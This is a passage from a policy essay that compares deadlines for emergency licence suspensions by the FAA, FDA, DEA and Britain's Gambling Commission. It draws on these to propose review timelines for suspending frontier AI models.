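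- It can ask the Board, within 48 hours of receiving the order, to review whether there really is an emergency. The Board has five days to respond, and if it finds no emergency, the order goes on hold.
- It can appeal against the order itself, and the Board has 60 days from the filing to decide.

The Board is a more independent judge than the Commerce Secretary would be under the FRONTIER Act. It does not have to accept the FAA's findings of fact, and in 2012 Congress removed a clause that had largely bound it to the FAA's reading of the rules.

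Congress added the five-day review in April 2000, after the FAA grounded Bob Hoover, a famous aerobatics pilot whom several doctors had found fit to fly. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*, which criticises how the review worked in its first six months, describes the case of Baird, a flight dispatcher who had trained at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. An FAA audit found that the university's records did not prove its students had completed enough hours.

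| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1999 | Baird starts work as a dispatcher at Continental Airlines |
| March 2000 | She learns of the audit and promptly sends the FAA certified details of her training |
| March to August 2000 | The FAA does not reply |
| 17 August 2000 | The FAA suspends her certificate by emergency order |
| 29 August 2000 | A judge at the Board refuses to put the order on hold |
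| 28 October 2000 | Last day for the Board's final decision, if she appealed on the day of the ruling |

The ruling came 12 days after the order. The statutory periods add up to about a week, but they start when the holder receives the order, so slow delivery may explain the difference. AVweb does not report the Board's final decision.

The judge, William Fowler, called the FAA's five months of silence "quite dismaying" but still upheld the emergency order. Under rules the Board adopted in 2000, he had to assume that the FAA's allegations were true, and Baird could not offer evidence against them. He could decide only whether the FAA had abused its discretion by treating those allegations as an emergency. The FAA alleged that nobody could show Baird was fully qualified, which, if assumed true, was a serious safety problem. Her certificate depended on records that someone else had kept badly,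 much as a developer's licence might depend on its auditor's files.

None of the first 24 people to request this review won a stay. Fowler rejected six requests for procedural faults, such as missing the 48-hour deadline or leaving out a copy of the order, and denied the other 18. One of those 18 came from a pilot called Esser, whose alleged violations were about 17 months old. Fowler reasoned that a serious situation can be an "emergency" even if it is not urgent. The article quotes him as saying "It would be hard to think of any" when asked what could ever justify a stay.

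Judges may have become more willing to rule for holders since then. But in those first months, the five-day deadline gave holders a fast ruling in a dispute they had little chance of winning. The 60-day deadline helped them much more, because at that stage the Board had to consider whether the allegations were true.

### Food: a hearing within two days

Food factories and warehouses that supply the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under 21 U.S.C. § 350d, the FDA can suspend a facility's registration if its food has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. This applies to the facility that caused the danger, and to any facility that only packed or stored the food but knew, or had reason to know, of the danger. A similar test would suit compute providers, which should not lose their licences over a customer's model that they had no reason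 to suspect.

The FDA must offer a facility an informal hearing within two business days of the order suspending its registration, unless the two sides agree on another time. The hearing covers why the registration should be reinstated and what the facility must do to get it back. OpenAI waited 12 days for Italy's data-protection authority to publish a list of such requirements, and the Commerce Department never published one for Anthropic.

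The law is much looser after the hearing and sets no date for the FDA's decision. If the agency keeps the suspension in place, the facility must submit a plan to correct the problem, which the FDA has to review within 14 days "or such other time period as determined by the Secretary". The 14 days are therefore not a firm deadline, and a factory could still be closed months after its hearing without the FDA having missed any date set by law.

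Only the FDA's commissioner can suspend a factory's registration or restore it. This makes a rash suspension less likely, but a factory that has fixed its fault may have to wait until the commissioner has time to restore its registration.

The statute also combines registration with licensing. The FDA cannot require approval before a facility registers, but it can require it before a suspended facility returns. A government that did not want to license every frontier developer could do the same, letting companies register freely and requiring only suspended ones to get permission before returning.

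### Controlled drugs: a 180-day goal

Doctors, pharmacies and drug companies must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to handle drugs such as opioid painkillers. Section 824(d) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code allows a registration to be suspended immediately where there is "an imminent danger to the public health or safety". The suspension lasts until the case ends, including any court review, unless the government withdraws it or a court dissolves it. The law sets no deadline for the hearing or the decision.

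In February 2006, a federal judge dissolved a pharmacy's suspension because the DEA had not given it a timely hearing. The agency responded with an internal timetable, under which the hearing would begin within 60 days of a suspension, the administrative judge's recommendation would reach the head of the agency within 150 days, and the final decision would follow within 180. Extra time that the suspended party requested did not count toward these limits.

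The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *The Drug Enforcement Administration’s Adjudication of Registrant Actions* (2014) checked what happened next. These are the average times for immediate suspensions in which a judge made a recommendation:

| Stage | Goal | 2008 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From suspension until the judge's office forwards the case | 150 days | 416 days | 274 days |
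| From then until the final decision | 30 days | 231 days | 185 days |
| Total | 180 days | 647 days | 459 days |

Holders caused some of the delay. They asked for extra time in 28 of these 41 cases. In one case that lasted more than four years, the judge granted 19 extensions. When holders did not ask for extra time, the judges' office finished in 105 days on average, well within its goal.

This does not explain the delay in the office of the agency's head, where cases arrived after the judge had finished with them. That office took 203 days on average and met the 30-day goal in only one case. In 13 of the cases, the agency's precedents required revocation, for example because a state had already taken away a doctor's licence to practise. Deciding those should have been little more than paperwork, but they also took the office 203 days on average, apparently because they waited in the same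 queue as the difficult cases.

In 2012, holders under immediate suspension waited about three months longer for a decision than those who could keep working, whose cases averaged 371 days. Staff said they dealt with suspensions first, so perhaps those cases were harder. The workload had also grown, from five or six immediate suspensions a year when the DEA wrote the timetable to 41 in 2012. An AI regulator would have far fewer cases, but it could have similar delays if every decision needed one official's signature.

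The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that most cases end without a final decision, for example through a negotiated settlement. The DEA opened 505 cases between 2008 and 2012, including ordinary cases without an immediate suspension, and issued 178 final decisions. These figures do not give a settlement rate, because some decisions concerned older cases and some new cases were still open. A doctor who cannot prescribe painkillers for over a year has a strong reason to settle, even with a good defence. A developer whose main model is offline would be under similar pressure.

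### How the DEA came to use its power less

Although the DEA can suspend people indefinitely, its immediate suspensions fell from 59 in the 2011 financial year to six in 2017. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) criticised the agency for rarely using this power, its strongest tool, during the opioid crisis, and found that it still struggled to make final decisions on time.

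Officials gave several reasons for the fall, including the end of a large operation against Florida pain clinics, poor relations between investigators and lawyers, and a court case about Cardinal Health, a drug distributor. On 3 February 2012, a federal judge blocked the company's suspension because he could not tell from the government's evidence why the danger was imminent. The government brought more evidence 26 days later, on 29 February, and he let the suspension take effect. According to a DEA lawyer, the judge said he would never have blocked it if he had seen all the evidence at the start.

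In 2016, Congress narrowed the definition of imminent danger, so the DEA must now show a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat caused by the holder's failure to meet its obligations. The change cannot explain most of the decline in immediate suspensions, because they had already fallen to five in 2015. The narrower definition would suit AI poorly, since a developer can meet every obligation and still have a dangerous model.

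Slow cases can weaken a revocation even after the agency wins. Some people reapplied immediately after losing their registration and got a new one. In one such case, a DEA lawyer said officials were "worn out" after years on the original revocation, so they considered a weaker agreement instead. In 2021, Congress let the government bar people with a history of suspensions or revocations from registering again.

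### Gambling: "as soon as reasonably practicable"

The British Gambling Commission can suspend an operator's licence when it opens a review or while the review is under way. The Gambling Commission's *Licensing, Compliance and Enforcement Policy*, a response to a public consultation, lists what it has to suspect:

- the operator has run its business in a way that conflicts with the aims of gambling regulation
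- it has broken a licence condition
- it has failed to cooperate with the review
- it is unsuitable to hold the licence

An operator may lose its licence on suspicion alone. It can ask for a hearing before a panel of commissioners, and the Commission will list the hearing "as soon as reasonably practicable".

Most respondents to the consultation supported this wording, but some asked what it meant, since every day matters to a suspended business. Others asked whether a suspension stays in force during a challenge, and whether officials could fairly review a decision by other officials. On the last point, the Gambling Commission replied that its commissioners are not its employees, so they are somewhat separate from the staff who suspend licences. It also said it would normally talk to an operator before suspending its licence. It kept the wording about hearings without defining it and did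 not say whether a challenge affects the suspension.

The DEA's regulations require its judges and its head to decide "as soon as practicable", which is almost the same commitment as the Gambling Commission's. The Commission may well honour it better, but an operator can't plan around such wording when the DEA's version has allowed waits of more than a year.

### What happens when the date passes

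A deadline is only useful if there is a consequence when an official misses it. The simplest consequence is that the order lapses, as a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would after 45 days. This puts pressure on officials to finish on time.

A suspension that lapses at a deadline also gives the licence holder a reason to stall. Most of the suspended DEA registrants in the Inspector General's figures asked for extra time, though all they could gain was a better-prepared defence. A developer would gain much more from delay if its model returned automatically on day 45. Any extra time the developer requests should therefore extend the deadline, as it did under the DEA's timetable.

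The order can instead stay in force, as it did when the DEA missed its 180-day goal. The agency then loses nothing by delaying. The DEA's decisions took over a year on average, but the Inspector General found that it had complied with the law throughout because the law set no time limits.

The aviation statute doesn't specify what happens if the Board misses its five-day or 60-day deadline. It puts an emergency order on hold only if the Board finds that there is no emergency, so an order would probably stay in effect if the Board didn't rule. The pilot would have to ask a court to make the Board decide.

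American courts can compel an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably, and a fixed deadline makes such a case much easier to argue. On day 61, a pilot only has to show that the deadline has passed, while a British casino would have to persuade a judge that an earlier hearing had been reasonably practicable. But an order to decide does not lift the suspension, and the decision may go against the licence holder. The pharmacy in the 2006 case did better because the judge dissolved its suspension.

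Neither automatic result suits a frontier model, because both let an official's delay decide the case. The law could instead send the case to a judge as soon as the deadline passes, and give the judge a few days to decide whether the suspension should continue until the agency finishes. An agency that missed the deadline would lose control of the case, but the model would stay suspended until the judge had looked at the evidence.

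### Would a short deadline produce careless decisions?

Testing a frontier model is difficult, and a rushed regulator might misunderstand the results. It might leave a suspension in place when in doubt, as the Supreme Court expected in *Mallen*, or release a dangerous model because it lacked the time to find the problem.

The due-process example used invented figures: a 30% chance of error, a daily cost of $10 million to the developer and daily harm of $50 million. Suppose the law cuts the time for a decision from 60 days to 14. With those figures, this saves the developer 0.3 × $10m × 46 = $138 million on average. Suppose also that if the regulator releases a dangerous model, it takes 30 days to notice and suspend it again. Releasing every dangerous model would then cost 0.7 × $50m × 30 = $1,050 million on average. The shorter deadline is therefore worth having only if the rush causes the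 regulator to release fewer than about 13% of dangerous models.

That condition is hard to meet, so the objection is strong when the choice is between two weeks and two months, but weak against a 60-day limit where decisions have been taking 459 days. On the same figures, the extra 399 days cost the developer almost $1,200 million on average, which is more than the harm from releasing every dangerous model for a month. No one should run a regulator that way, and the calculation leaves out harm that can't be undone. But a delay that long is justified only if it makes decisions far more accurate, and the DEA's 13 straightforward cases suggest that much of its delay didn't improve accuracy at all.

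The aviation system answers the objection better, at least on paper. It sets one deadline for deciding whether the suspension can wait and another for deciding whether the FAA is right. Under a similar procedure for AI, a reviewer with five days would not have to understand why a model behaves as it does or whether a repair will hold up against new attacks, because the full hearing could deal with those questions.

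In the nerve-agent case, a five-day review could cover three simpler matters:

- whether the auditor's test still works on the version that was online
- whether blocking questions about chemistry would be enough for now
- how long officials had known about the problem before they called it an emergency

The developer would need to be able to submit evidence on all of them. Under the rules that Fowler applied in 2000, the developer could not have shown that it had already fixed the filter, because he had to assume that the allegations were true. Letting the developer contest everything would also be a mistake, because it would turn the five days into a rushed trial. A sensible middle course is to require officials to show that their evidence is credible and that waiting would be dangerous, but not to prove the whole case.

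Officials would also have to present their evidence at the start, which the DEA failed to do with Cardinal Health. An AI regulator should be able to do this, because it needs the test results to justify a suspension. If it can't produce them within five days, the developer has good reason to question the basis for the suspension.
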